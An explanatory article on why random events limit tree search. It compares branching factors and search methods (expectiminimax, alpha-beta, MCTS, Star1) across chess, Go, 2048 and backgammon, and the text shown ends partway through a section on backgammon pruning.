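# Why randomness limits tree search: branching factors in stochastic environments and in chess

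## How a search tree works and what random events add to it

Tree search is a way for a computer program to choose an action. The program lists the actions available in the current situation, works out where each would lead, and repeats this from each resulting situation for as many steps as time allows. It then takes the first action of the best sequence it found. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) traces the design to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same design.

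In chess, every move has one result. In backgammon, however, players roll dice before every move, the number puzzle 2048 adds a tile on a random square after every move, and a robot moving down a corridor may slip and stop short. A program that plans in such settings has to consider every possible random outcome of each action, so the number of cases grows much faster. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013) wrote in "Monte Carlo *-Minimax Search" that classic search methods manage only shallow searches in large games of chance. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in "Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games", still give exponential growth from random events as the reason looking many turns ahead is hard.

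### The game tree and minimax

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In a board game, it consists of the position and whose turn it is. The root of the *game tree* is the present state. Each legal move is a branch from the root to the state it produces, and further moves branch from there in the same way. A state where a player has to choose a move is a *decision node*, and b is the number of moves available there. The *leaves* are the states where the search stops. Depth is measured in *plies*, where a ply is one player's turn.

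The tree is usually far larger than the set of states, because different orders of play can lead to the same position. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions by Plaat's count, while two players can fill the nine squares in up to 9! = 362,880 orders.

A small tree can show how a program chooses a move. Two players, Max and Min, alternate and choose between two moves on each turn. The search looks three plies ahead, starting with Max, so the tree has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves. From left to right, their values to Max are 3, 5, 2, 6, 0, 1, 9 and 4.

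If the game is over at a leaf, the leaf's value is the result. Most games end too deep in the tree for the search to reach, so the program applies an *evaluation function*, a formula or neural network that estimates the value of a state without searching further. In chess the traditional formula is a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility and king safety. Plaat notes that such estimates are crude because they consider the static features of a position and miss captures that are about to happen. Searching deeper before applying the formula partly compensates for this.

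The program now works upwards from the leaves, using a procedure called *minimax*. Max has the last turn and takes the better leaf of each pair, which gives 5, 6, 1 and 9. One ply higher, Min takes the smaller value of each pair, 5 on the left and 1 on the right. At the root Max therefore goes left, and the position is worth 5. The 9 on the right is the best leaf in the tree, but if Max went right, Min would choose the branch worth 1 instead.

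With b moves at every node and a depth of d plies, a tree has b^d leaves. Most of the nodes are leaves, so b^d is also a fair measure of the running time. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the choice at the root. In the best case it examines about the square root of the number of leaves, for example a thousand instead of a million. It can then search twice as deep in the same time, though the running time still grows exponentially with depth.

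### Markov decision processes

Many problems of planning under chance have no opponent, and the standard way to describe them is as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP with four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The planner knows the table and always sees which state it is in, so it is uncertain only about what will happen next.

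A Berkeley lecture on edX uses the example of a robot car that is cool, warm or overheated and drives either slow or fast at each step. Driving slow earns 1 point and driving fast earns 2. A cool car stays cool if it drives slow, but if it drives fast, it is equally likely to stay cool or turn warm. A warm car that drives slow is equally likely to cool down or stay warm. If it drives fast, it overheats, which deducts 10 points and ends the run. The aim is to collect as many points as possible on average.

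### Chance nodes

In minimax, Min picks the result that is worst for Max, but dice land at random. Minimax therefore needs a third kind of node to handle dice, the *chance node*, where a random event decides what happens next. A chance node has one child for each of the n distinct outcomes, and its value is the average of its children's values, each weighted by its probability.

Cafiero (2026), in *Expectiminimax*, works out two such nodes, both with outcomes of probability 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The children of the first are worth 12, 9 and 3, so the node is worth

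1/6 × 12 + 2/3 × 9 + 1/6 × 3 = 2 + 6 + 0.5 = 8.5.

The children of the second node are worth −18, 21 and 6, and the same sum gives −3 + 14 + 1 = 12. If Max could move to either node, the second would be the better choice, even though it carries a one-in-six risk of the worst possible result. A program that always assumed the worst roll would compare 3 with −18 and choose the first.

The full rule is *expectiminimax*, which Cohen-Solal and Cazenave credit to Donald Michie in 1966. Write V(s, d) for the value of state s with d plies left to search, Q(s, a, d) for the value of making move a there, h(s) for the evaluation function, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that move a leads from s to s′. Lanctot and colleagues set out the recursion as follows:

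- V(s, d) = h(s), if d = 0 or the game is over;
- V(s, d) = the maximum of Q(s, a, d) over all moves a, if it is Max's turn;
- V(s, d) = the minimum of Q(s, a, d) over all moves a, if it is Min's turn;
- Q(s, a, d) = the sum of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, d − 1) over all possible next states s′.

For an MDP the third line drops out, and the rule then goes by the name *expectimax*.

When a search tree averages over random events, the evaluation function has to get the sizes of its values right. Under minimax only the order of the leaves matters, because taking a maximum or a minimum doesn't depend on how far apart the values are. UMass Amherst's lecture *Adversarial Search Continued* (2011) stresses that this no longer holds once a tree has chance nodes. In Cafiero's example, suppose a second evaluation function returned 13 for the leaf worth 21 and agreed with the first on everything else. It would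 rank all six leaves in the same order, but the value of the second node would fall from 12 to about 6.7, and Max would switch to the other move.

### From b^d leaves to (b × n)^d

In a tree with chance nodes, each decision node has b moves and each move has n random outcomes, so one ply leads from each decision node to b × n new ones. After d plies the tree has (b × n)^d = b^d × n^d leaves, so randomness multiplies the number of leaves by n^d.

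If a game has 2 moves per turn and no chance, a 3-ply search tree has 2^3 = 8 leaves. If each move has 3 random outcomes, the tree has 6^3 = 216 leaves, or 27 times as many. Without chance, the search could go more than seven plies deep before reaching 216 leaves.

Ballard (1983), in *The *-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, considered trees in which every decision node and every chance node has N children. Adding the chance nodes increases the number of leaves from N^D to N^(2D), so the same amount of search reaches half the depth. More generally, with b moves at each decision node and n outcomes at each chance node, the reachable depth is multiplied by log b / (log b + log n). Two outcomes per move reduce the depth only slightly in a game with thirty moves to choose from each turn. If n is the square of b, the search reaches only a third of the depth.

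Papers do not all count search depth the same way. *How fast can a parent estimate the value of their children?* (2026), for example, counts every level of chance nodes as a level of depth, so three plies of the toy game would have depth 6. The order of events also matters a little. In backgammon, players roll the dice before they move, so the player about to choose has already seen the first roll. As Ballard points out, the search can then leave out that roll's other results. In the toy game this would cut the 216 leaves to 72, but the growth from each ply to the next would stay the same.

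The formula describes trees, which some problems do not need. The robot car has three states. A program can work out the best score from each of them with one step left, use those three numbers to get the scores with two steps left, and continue for any number of steps. The work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Kaelbling and colleagues describe this method, called value iteration. It requires a table with an entry for every state, which is infeasible for most board games, so they still require a tree that grows exponentially.

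### Why a plan under randomness has to be a policy

In a world without chance, a plan for one player is a path through the tree. The planner knows the result of each action beforehand, so a list of actions determines everything that will happen. Under randomness, the same list can lead to different states each time, and the best second action may depend on how the first one turned out. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore define a plan as a mapping from situations to actions, which is called a *policy*.

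The robot car shows the difference in points. Let it start cool with two steps to go. There are four fixed sequences, and their average scores are easy to compute:

- slow, slow: 1 + 1 = 2;
- slow, fast: 1 + 2 = 3;
- fast, slow: 2 + 1 = 3;
- fast, fast: 2 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−10) = −2.

The best policy is to drive fast, check the engine, and then drive fast again for 2 more points if the car is still cool, or slow for 1 more if it is warm. The average is 2 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3.5, which no fixed sequence reaches. The gap is much wider in an example from a course at Northeastern University, where the four possible two-step plans score 15, 15, 20 and 20, while the best policy scores 30.

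There are also far more policies than action sequences. If a single player makes all three choices in the toy game with 2 moves and 3 outcomes, there are 2^3 = 8 action sequences. A policy must specify one move at the start, one for each of the 3 outcomes that may follow, and one for each of the 9 situations that may follow those, which makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 decisions. With two options for each, there are 2^13 = 8,192 policies. (The tree has 43 decision nodes, but the other 30 can be reached only through moves that the policy does not make.) Kaelbling and colleagues give a rule that leads to the same total. It can be written as P(t) = A × P(t − 1)^O, where P(t) is the number of policies for t steps, A is the number of actions and O is the number of outcomes. For the toy game, this gives 2 policies for one step, 2 × 2^3 = 16 for two steps and 2 × 16^3 = 8,192 for three.

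| Plies | Action sequences | Leaves with chance | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 216 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,296 | about 1.1 trillion |

Expectimax finds the value of the best of the 8,192 policies without trying them one by one. It settles each decision node separately, from the bottom of the tree up, and looks at only 216 leaves. It does not have to store the best policy either, because, according to the Berkeley lecture, it computes an action only for the current state. The player makes that move, sees the chance outcome, and searches again from the new state. Each search still has to look at every outcome, because the value used to choose the first move assumes a good reply to each one.

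### Monte Carlo tree search

All the methods so far expand the tree to the same depth everywhere. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 for the board game Go, builds the tree gradually, mostly where it looks promising. Plaat describes it as a loop of four steps.

1. *Selection.* The program walks down from the root through the part of the tree it has already built, choosing a move at each node by a rule that favours moves with good results and moves it has seldom tried.
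2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. *Simulation.* From the new state it plays on to the end of the game, choosing moves by some quick policy, which may be purely random.
4. *Backpropagation.* It passes the result back up the path and updates the number of visits and wins at each node on the way.

After perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 rounds the program plays the move with the most visits at the root.

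The most common selection rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It scores a move as w/v + C × √(ln T / v), where w is the number of wins that followed the move, v the number of visits to it, T the number of visits to the node above, and C a constant that sets how much the program explores. In Plaat's example, C is 1 and the root has two moves. After one simulation of each, the first has won and the second has lost. Their scores are 1.83 and 0.83, so the program tries the first again. The square-root term keeps rising for a move that gets no visits. Even if the first move won every time, the second move's score would overtake it after ten simulations in total, 1.52 to 1.51, and the program would try the second move next.

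Go involves no dice, so the randomness here comes from the search, not the game. Course slides from the University of Illinois distinguish "stochastic search" from "stochastic games". MCTS can also handle games with random events. Lanctot and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the usual method is to sample one outcome each time the search reaches a chance node, and that nobody knew how well this worked in general.

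### Two meanings of "full rollout"

People sometimes use "full rollout" for two procedures that require very different amounts of computation. One expands every move and every outcome down to a given depth d. "Full-width search" is a clearer name for this procedure, and its computation grows exponentially, as (b × n)^d. The other plays a single continuation to the end of the game, with a fixed policy choosing the moves and a random draw settling each chance event. This is what *rollout* normally means, and it is the third step of MCTS. Its computation is proportional to the length of the game.

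At a depth of 20 plies, the toy game has 6^20 leaves, about 3.7 million billion. One rollout of the same length takes 20 moves and 20 random draws, and ten thousand rollouts take 200,000 of each. Backgammon players used rollouts to analyze positions. The UMass Amherst lecture describes playing a position to completion several thousand times with different dice and assuming that the play with the best record is the best one. For a plain count of wins and losses, ten thousand rollouts give a standard error of at most half a percentage point, however many outcomes each roll has.

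A rollout estimates the value of a position under the policy used to play it out, and that policy may be poor. Suppose that the robot car is cool, has two steps left, and chooses its second action by tossing a coin. Rollouts that begin with "fast" then average 0.5, the mean of 3 and −2, while rollouts that begin with "slow" average 2.5, the mean of 2 and 3. With good play afterwards, however, "fast" is worth 3.5 and "slow" only 3. Choosing the action with the higher rollout average therefore gives the wrong move, and a million more rollouts would not correct it. MCTS can correct it, because its selection step comes to choose "slow" when the engine is warm, and later simulations that pass through that state no longer depend on a coin. A better rollout policy would also help.

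The depth a full-width search can reach, expanding every move and outcome, depends on b × n (moves times outcomes) and on the time available. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave allowed ten seconds per action in their experiments, which they describe as the usual order of magnitude in competition. A program that evaluates a million leaves a second can evaluate ten million in that time. That is enough for eight plies in the toy game, so the familiar claim that randomness makes full-width search infeasible after a level or two is false there. The third ply is out of reach once b × n exceeds about 215, and the second is out of reach above roughly 3,200. The UMass Amherst lecture puts the effective branching factor of backgammon at 400, which limits full-width search to two plies at this speed. A program may still play well on two plies if its evaluation function is good enough, and one that samples outcomes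 is not bound by the limit.

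## Chess and Go: branching factors compared with games of chance

Chess has no random events, so n is 1 and a tree of d plies has b^d leaves. A player has about 31 to 35 legal moves on average over whole games, but only 20 in the starting position. There are 400 ways to play the first two plies, 119 million to play the first six, and 3.2 billion to play the first seven.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimated the size of the whole chess tree, and *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) goes through the steps. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, a figure that goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, according to The Spectator's *It's a knockout*. One move by each side then gives about 900 possibilities, rounded up to 1,000. A typical game lasts 40 such pairs of moves, so there are about 1,000^40 = 10^120 ways to play. The exponent would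 be 118 without the rounding, and 123 with 35 moves per position. A tree of any of these sizes is far too large to search in full, so a chess program has to stop at a limited depth and skip most of the positions above it.

### Alpha-beta pruning

The eight-leaf tree used earlier to explain minimax can also show how alpha-beta pruning works. Its leaves are worth 3, 5, 2, 6, 0, 1, 9 and 4 to Max, and the turns go Max, Min, Max. The program works from left to right:

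- In the first pair, Max would take the 5. Min can steer into this pair, so the left half is worth at most 5.
- In the second pair, Max would take the 6. Min prefers the first pair, so the left half is worth exactly 5.
- In the third pair, Max would take the 1. Min can steer into this pair, so the right half is worth at most 1.
- Max already has 5 on the left and won't go right, whatever the last pair contains. The program skips the 9 and the 4.

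Alpha is the value Max can already guarantee, and beta is the highest value Min has to allow Max. The program stops searching a node once alpha is at least as high as beta. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) calls this exact pruning because it leads to the same choice as minimax.

The number of leaves the program can skip depends on the order in which it tries the moves. Here it looked at six of the eight. If the 6 had come before the 2, it would have skipped the 2 as well, because the 6 alone would have made that pair worse for Min than the 5. If it had started with the right half, and with the 9 and the 4 within that half, it would have looked at all eight.

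To prove that a position is worth exactly 5, a program must show that Max can get at least 5 and that Min can keep Max from getting more than 5. The first proof needs one good move at each of Max's turns and every possible reply at each of Min's. The second needs every possible move at each of Max's turns and one good reply at each of Min's. Each proof branches only on every other ply, so it has about b^(d/2) leaves instead of b^d.

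Plaat gives the exact minimum as b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The −1 appears because the two proofs share one leaf. For the small tree, the minimum is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 leaves. For a tree with a million leaves (b = 10, d = 6), it is 1,999, so the usual "square root" estimate is about half the true minimum. In chess, with 35 moves per position, a six-ply search needs at least 85,749 leaves instead of 1.8 billion. A billion leaves would be enough for ten plies, with most of them unused.

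A program would have to know the best moves beforehand to reach this minimum. In practice it guesses them from shallower searches. It searches to depth 1, then to depth 2, and so on until time runs out, a procedure called *iterative deepening*. The early rounds take little time compared with the last one, and the best move from one round is usually a good first guess for the next. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move tried is the best one at more than 90% of nodes.

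### Transposition tables

In chess, as in tic-tac-toe, different move orders often lead to the same position. After six plies, the 119 million possible sequences lead to only 9.4 million different positions. After ten plies, 69 trillion sequences lead to 85 billion positions, about 800 times fewer.

A *transposition table* stores each position the program has searched, along with its value, the depth of the search and the best move found. When the program reaches the position again, it can look up the result. It also uses the stored best moves to order moves in the next round of iterative deepening.

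The transposition table has to fit in memory. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish chess project, compares table sizes in games with four minutes per player plus 2.4 seconds per move. Cutting the table from 256 megabytes to 1 megabyte lowered the program's rating by about 95 Elo points. A player rated 95 points below an opponent can expect to score about 37%. These tables probably help more than the test shows, since even the weakest version had a small one.

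### How deep a leading chess engine searches

Stockfish is the strongest chess engine and regularly wins the engine championships. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. It still uses alpha-beta tree search, combined with statistical heuristics and neural network inference, according to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, a 2026 processor benchmark that uses the program.

*Useful data* defines Stockfish's effective branching factor B by the equation nodes = B^depth, and gives node counts for searches from the starting position. Version 17 reached depth 50 after 422,735,554 nodes, which gives a B of 1.49, the fiftieth root of that number. The same version had a B of 2.27 at depth 10 and 1.95 at depth 20. At depth 49, version 10 had a B of 1.68, against 1.49 for version 17. This difference means that version 10 needed 338 times as many nodes to reach that depth.

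Less data is available for the newer versions. In *Stockfish 18 is here!*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, a user posted the output of one long search from the starting position, which reached depth 60 after 5.5 billion nodes and nearly three and a half hours. That gives a B of about 1.45. This is one run on one computer, but it fits the trend.

The Chess Programming Wiki defines the effective branching factor differently, as the average growth in nodes from one round of iterative deepening to the next. By that measure, the depth-50 search has a branching factor of about 1.41. In pure minimax, it equals the average number of legal moves.

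These depth figures are only nominal, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains. Stockfish follows promising lines further and breaks off unpromising ones sooner, so it hasn't examined every line of 50 moves. A full tree of that depth would have about 10^77 leaves, and even perfect alpha-beta pruning would leave about 10^39.

Even in very shallow searches, Stockfish examines far fewer positions than exact alpha-beta would require. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes matches in which Stockfish searched an average of 338 nodes per move at depth 5. With 35 moves per position, exact alpha-beta must examine at least 44,099 leaves at that depth, about 130 times as many. Transpositions can explain only part of the difference, because five plies from the starting position there are about six times as many sequences as positions. Most of the saving must come from skipping moves that look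 bad, some of which may be good. Shannon distinguished "Type A" programs, which search every move, from "Type B" programs, which search selected moves. Stockfish combines the exact pruning of Type A with a great deal of Type B's selection.

### Branching factors of chess, Go and three games of chance

The table below compares the trees without pruning. *Best-First and Depth-First Minimax Search in Practice* (2015) gives the figures for checkers, Othello and chess. The last column is the depth d at which (b × n)^d reaches a billion, which is 9 divided by the base-10 logarithm of b × n. Searching a billion leaves takes about 17 minutes at a million leaves per second.

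| Game | Moves (b) | Outcomes (n) | b × n | Kind of figure | Plies for a billion leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3 | 1 | 3 | average | 18.9 |
| Othello | 10 | 1 | 10 | average | 9.0 |
| Chess | 35 | 1 | 35 | average | 5.8 |
| Chinese dark chess, first ply | 8 | 7 | 56 | exact, after symmetry | – |
| 2048 | 4 | 30 | 120 | upper limit | 4.3 |
| Go | 250 | 1 | 250 | average | 3.8 |
| Backgammon | 20 | 21 | 420 | average moves, exact outcomes | 3.4 |
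| Chinese dark chess, second ply | 31 | 14 | 434 | maximum | 3.4 |

Checkers has so few moves because a player who can capture must do so. International draughts, which uses a larger board, averages about 8 moves. Using 31 moves for chess instead of 35 would raise the depth from 5.8 to 6.0 plies. This agrees fairly well with the exact counts from the starting position, where a billion leaves cover all six-ply sequences but not all seven-ply ones.

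The backgammon figure comes from 21 distinct rolls with about 20 legal moves each. The UMass Amherst lecture rounds it to 400, which makes almost no difference to the search depth.

In 2048, the new tile can be a 2 or a 4, so each empty square allows two outcomes. The table assumes 15 empty squares, which can happen only at the start of a game. With eight empty squares, b × n is at most 4 × 16 = 64, and a search of a billion leaves reaches 5.0 plies. By this measure, 2048 is closer to chess than to backgammon.

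Chinese dark chess starts with 32 pieces face down on 32 squares. Players take turns either flipping a piece or moving one that is already face up. Hsu, in *Chance Node Searching*, counts 8 × 7 = 56 results for the first ply. The board's symmetry reduces the 32 squares to 8, and the 14 kinds of piece reduce to 7 because the first player takes whichever colour turns up. Neither reduction applies on the second ply, where flipping one of the 31 remaining face-down pieces can give up to 31 × 14 = 434 results, more than the 361 possible first moves in Go. The table gives no depth for the 56 because it applies only to the first ply.

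Extra computing power adds little search depth in the games near the bottom of the table. Searching a hundred times as many leaves adds 1.3 plies in chess, 0.8 in Go and just under 0.8 in backgammon.

### How programs mastered Go

On these numbers, Go is nearly as hard to search as backgammon, and for a long time programs played it badly. Plaat says that the early ones were built like chess programs, with minimax and an evaluation function based on the influence of the stones, and that they got no further than mid-amateur level. MCTS, which arrived in 2006, improved play greatly, but not enough to beat the best players. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined MCTS with neural networks. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017.

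Go still had the same number of legal moves, but the program no longer had to search them all equally. Cohen-Solal describes two changes to MCTS in AlphaZero, a later program of the same kind. An evaluation function replaces the random playouts, and a learned policy gives each move a probability before the search has tried it. The selection rule multiplies the exploration term by this probability, giving C × P × √T / (1 + v), where P is the learned probability, T the number of visits to the position, v the number of visits to the move and C a constant.

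Suppose that C is 1 and the program has run 10,000 simulations from a position. An untried move with a probability of one half would get an exploration term of 50, so the program would already have tried it. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 2,000 gets only 0.05. If untried moves start with a value of 0 and another move has an average result of 0.5, the program will choose that move over the unlikely one. With 250 legal moves, the program may therefore spend nearly all its simulations on a handful of them.

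The policy only postpones the other moves, so the search can still find them. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that many spectators took it for a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who later studied the program's data, wrote that it showed a human player would hardly have considered the move. AlphaGo hadn't been considering it a few turns earlier.

Search needed good guidance to play well. Cohen-Solal compared search methods on 22 board games without chance, with ten seconds per move, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against an opponent with learned evaluation functions, plain MCTS, which had none and relied on random playouts, averaged −0.94 on a small Go board, losing almost every game.

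The same experiments compared ordinary alpha-beta search with a version that searched only the k moves that had looked best in the previous round of iterative deepening. Cohen-Solal calls this version inexact because it can discard a winning move, but it scored higher in all 22 games. In chess it scored 0.14, while ordinary alpha-beta scored −0.36 against the same opponent. Cohen-Solal had tuned k beforehand, which somewhat favours the inexact version.

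*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* found that considering very few moves per position can be enough in chess. Its program, SOLIS, uses a learned model to pick three moves in each position, and considering more brought only marginal gains. At a depth of five plies, it searches at most 364 nodes. The larger version of SOLIS outscored Stockfish at depths 4 and 5 with both scoring methods tested. Stockfish normally searches far deeper, so this doesn't mean SOLIS is the stronger player, but it suggests that a good chess move is usually among a well-trained model's top three candidates.

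Training such a model can take a lot of computation. According to Cohen-Solal, AlphaZero needed about 2.3 trillion position evaluations to overtake the version of Stockfish available at the time at chess, and a single high-end graphics card would need more than 20 years to perform them.

### Choosing and averaging

Leaving out branches affects decision nodes and chance nodes very differently. Cafiero's second chance node has the values −18, 21 and 6, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If these were the values of three moves available to Max, the node would be worth 21, and a program that had searched only the second move would still have the right answer. Because they are random outcomes, the node is worth their weighted average, 12. If the program left out the −18 because it was bad and took the weighted average of the other two, it would get 18, ignoring the player's one-in-six chance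 of ending up with −18.

The same difference affects exact pruning. Hsu considers a chance node with seven equally likely outcomes, each worth between −10 and 10. If the first outcome is worth 3, the node's value could still be anywhere from −8.1 to 9, depending on the other six. If 3 were instead the value of the first of seven moves for Max, the node would be worth at least 3, which is often enough for an alpha-beta cutoff. Hsu explains that a program cannot simply pass alpha and beta down to the outcomes of a chance node, since the other outcomes may offset a very good or very bad one. In the basic version of the search, the program has to start searching each outcome with no bounds.

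Chess provides a rough measure of the extra work that chance nodes require. Stockfish normally needs an accurate value only for its best move and only has to prove that the others are no better. A setting called MultiPV makes it find several of the best moves and their values, which is a little closer to what a program must do at a chance node. According to *Useful data*, finding two moves instead of one lowered Stockfish 15.1's strength by about 97 Elo points in games with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. Finding five lowered it by about 235 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 21% against the normal version. MultiPV applies only to the position on the board, whereas a dice game has chance nodes at every ply of the search.

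A program can ignore an outcome if it is improbable enough. If outcomes are scored from −10 to 10, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 shifts the average by at most 0.01, however good or bad it is. When the outcomes are about equally likely, as with dice, the program can't ignore any of them.

A good policy therefore deepens search much more in Go than in backgammon. Suppose a policy narrows each turn to three moves. In Go, the branching factor falls from 250 to 3, and a search of a billion leaves reaches 18.9 plies instead of 3.8. In backgammon, the branching factor falls from 420 to 3 × 21 = 63, and the depth rises only from 3.4 to 5.0. Even a perfect policy, which always picked the best move, would leave 21 rolls per ply and a depth of 6.8. To search much deeper, a program must also reduce the number of rolls it considers. It can do so without favouring good or bad rolls by drawing a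 few at random.

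## Backgammon: how far a search of every dice roll can reach

Backgammon is a race between two players, who have 15 checkers each and move them in opposite directions around a board of 24 points. Players roll dice to determine how far they can move, then choose which checkers to move. A checker alone on a point is a *blot*, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. The first player to take all 15 checkers off the board wins. Both players can see the whole position, and the dice are the only source of chance.

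### Counting rolls and moves

Two dice can land in 36 ways, but a 5 and a 2 give the same choices as a 2 and a 5, so there are only 21 distinct rolls. Each of the six doubles has a probability of 1/36, and each of the other 15 rolls has a probability of 1/18. A program that weights the 21 rolls by these probabilities gets the same average as one that searches all 36 outcomes, with 42% less work at each chance node.

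A typical roll allows about 20 legal moves, though the number varies a great deal. A player who rolls a double plays the number four times instead of twice, which can allow far more combinations.

With the first roll known, the first ply has 20 branches, and every later ply multiplies the tree by 21 × 20 = 420.

| Plies | Backgammon, first roll known | Chess, 35 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 |
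| 2 | 8,400 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 3,528,000 | 42,875 |
| 4 | 1,481,760,000 | 1,500,625 |

A four-ply search in backgammon reaches 20 × 420³, or about 1.48 billion, positions, though some lecture notes give the figure as 1.2 billion. The tree is almost a thousand times as large as that for chess, even though a backgammon player has fewer moves to choose from. Without dice, four plies would give only 160,000 positions. The three unknown rolls multiply this by 21³ = 9,261.

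Because the first roll is known, a search of a billion leaves reaches about 3.9 plies, rather than the 3.4 given by (b × n)^d. Hauk (2004) converts the tree sizes into search times in *Search in Trees with Chance Nodes*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta. At 0.05 milliseconds per evaluation, about the speed of a strong neural network on a computer of that period, three plies take about three minutes, four plies 21 hours and five plies roughly a year.

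### BKG: knowledge in place of search

Hans Berliner, who wrote the program BKG at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, concluded from the number of branches that backgammon programs had to do without deep search. In *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (1977), he counted 21 rolls with about 40 legal plays each, or more than 800 branches at every node, and called a tree search "completely impractical". The 40 is an average over possible board positions. For positions from actual games, the paper gives about 17 plays per roll, or 357 branches.

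BKG searched one ply. It listed the legal plays for its roll, evaluated the position after each and chose the best. Chess programs of the time evaluated between 5,000 and 2 million leaves per move, so their designers left out any feature that was slow to compute. BKG had only a few dozen positions to evaluate, so it could spend much longer on each.

Some of BKG's knowledge came from averaging over dice rolls. To judge how exposed a blot was, the program went through every roll the opponent might throw, found the play that hit the most checkers for each one, and calculated the probability of a hit and the distance BKG would lose. This amounts to a small search of the opponent's next turn that evaluates only the blot's exposure.

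Once the two sides have passed each other, neither can hit or block the other, and BKG could use tables instead of estimates. For a player with up to eight checkers left, all close to the exit, the tables gave the expected number of rolls needed to remove them. Berliner describes a position where a player who has rolled 6-2 can play the 2 in two ways. Almost every human would choose the play that needs 2.748 more rolls on average, but the tables show that the other play needs 2.739. The choice affects the result only if one of the next two rolls is a double 1.

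In the middle of the game, BKG's lack of look-ahead caused mistakes. Earlier versions avoided every risk they could, because the formula counted the danger of being hit but not what the player would gain if the risk succeeded. Berliner's remedy was to sort positions into classes, estimate the chance of winning from each class, and average these estimates over the possible rolls, which is the same calculation as at a chance node. In one worked example, running with a single checker on a 6-1 wins an estimated 48% of the time and a more cautious play wins 57%. Berliner warned that the estimates behind these percentages were crude.

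BKG solved more than 70% of the problems in typical beginners' books. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) reports that a later version beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in a match to 7 points on July 15, 1979. Berliner conceded within weeks that the program had rolled well and made several technical errors, so the match is weak evidence of world-class play. It does show that a program could beat a top player without a deep tree search.

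The size of the tree was only part of the case against search. With 20 moves per roll, a two-ply search has 8,400 leaves, which is near the low end of what chess programs were handling in 1977, so the larger obstacle at that depth was probably BKG's slow evaluation. A three-ply search has 3.5 million leaves, too many for even the biggest chess searches Berliner mentions. Still, Ballard quotes a later remark by Berliner that a backgammon program would play better the deeper it could look.

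### Star1: stopping before the last roll

A program cannot simply pass alpha and beta through a chance node, so Ballard pruned there using the highest and lowest values that any position can have, U and L. After searching some of the node's outcomes, the program can assume U for all the others to get an upper bound on the average, and L to get a lower bound. If the upper bound is no higher than alpha, or the lower bound is no lower than beta, the remaining outcomes cannot affect the choice of move.

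Ballard's example has a chance node with three equally likely outcomes and values between −10 and 10. Max already has a move worth 4 elsewhere in the tree, and Min already has a way to hold Max to 5. The node's exact value matters only if it lies between 4 and 5, so the program searches it with the window [4, 5].

1. The program searches the first outcome and finds a value of 2. The node is now worth at least (2 − 10 − 10)/3 = −6 and at most (2 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7.33. This range includes the whole window, so the search has to go on.
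2. Before searching the second outcome, the program works out which values would settle the matter. If the second outcome is worth V, the node is worth at most (2 + V + 10)/3. This is 4 or less if V is 0 or less, and the program can then skip the third outcome.
3. To reach 5 for certain, the second outcome would have to satisfy (2 + V − 10)/3 ≥ 5, which requires a value of at least 23. No position is worth that much, so a cutoff at the upper end is impossible for now.
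4. The program therefore searches the second outcome with the window [0, 10]. As soon as it can prove that the outcome is worth 0 or less, it stops.

If the second outcome is worth 6, the node's value lies between −0.67 and 6. The third outcome gets the window [4, 7], because a value of 4 would make the average 4 and a value of 7 would make it 5. The windows usually get narrower as the program searches more outcomes.

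This procedure is *Star1*, named after the asterisk that Ballard used for chance nodes. In backgammon the outcomes are not equally likely, so each value has to be weighted by its probability. If S is the weighted sum of the values found so far, p the probability of the next outcome and R the total probability of those after it, the window for the next outcome is

from (alpha − S − U × R)/p to (beta − S − L × R)/p.

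With alpha = 4, beta = 5, S = 2/3 and p = R = 1/3, the formula gives 0 and 23, as before.

One cutoff can trigger several others. Suppose the second outcome leads to a decision for Min, and one of Min's moves leads to another chance node worth 0 or less. The program can then skip everything left to search under that chance node, Min's decision, the original chance node and the decision above it. Ballard points out that ordinary minimax trees have no counterpart to this.

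### Why the cutoffs come late

A chess program can reject a move once it finds one good reply, but at a chance node a program must first show that the rolls it hasn't searched can't raise the move's average value enough to make it worth playing.

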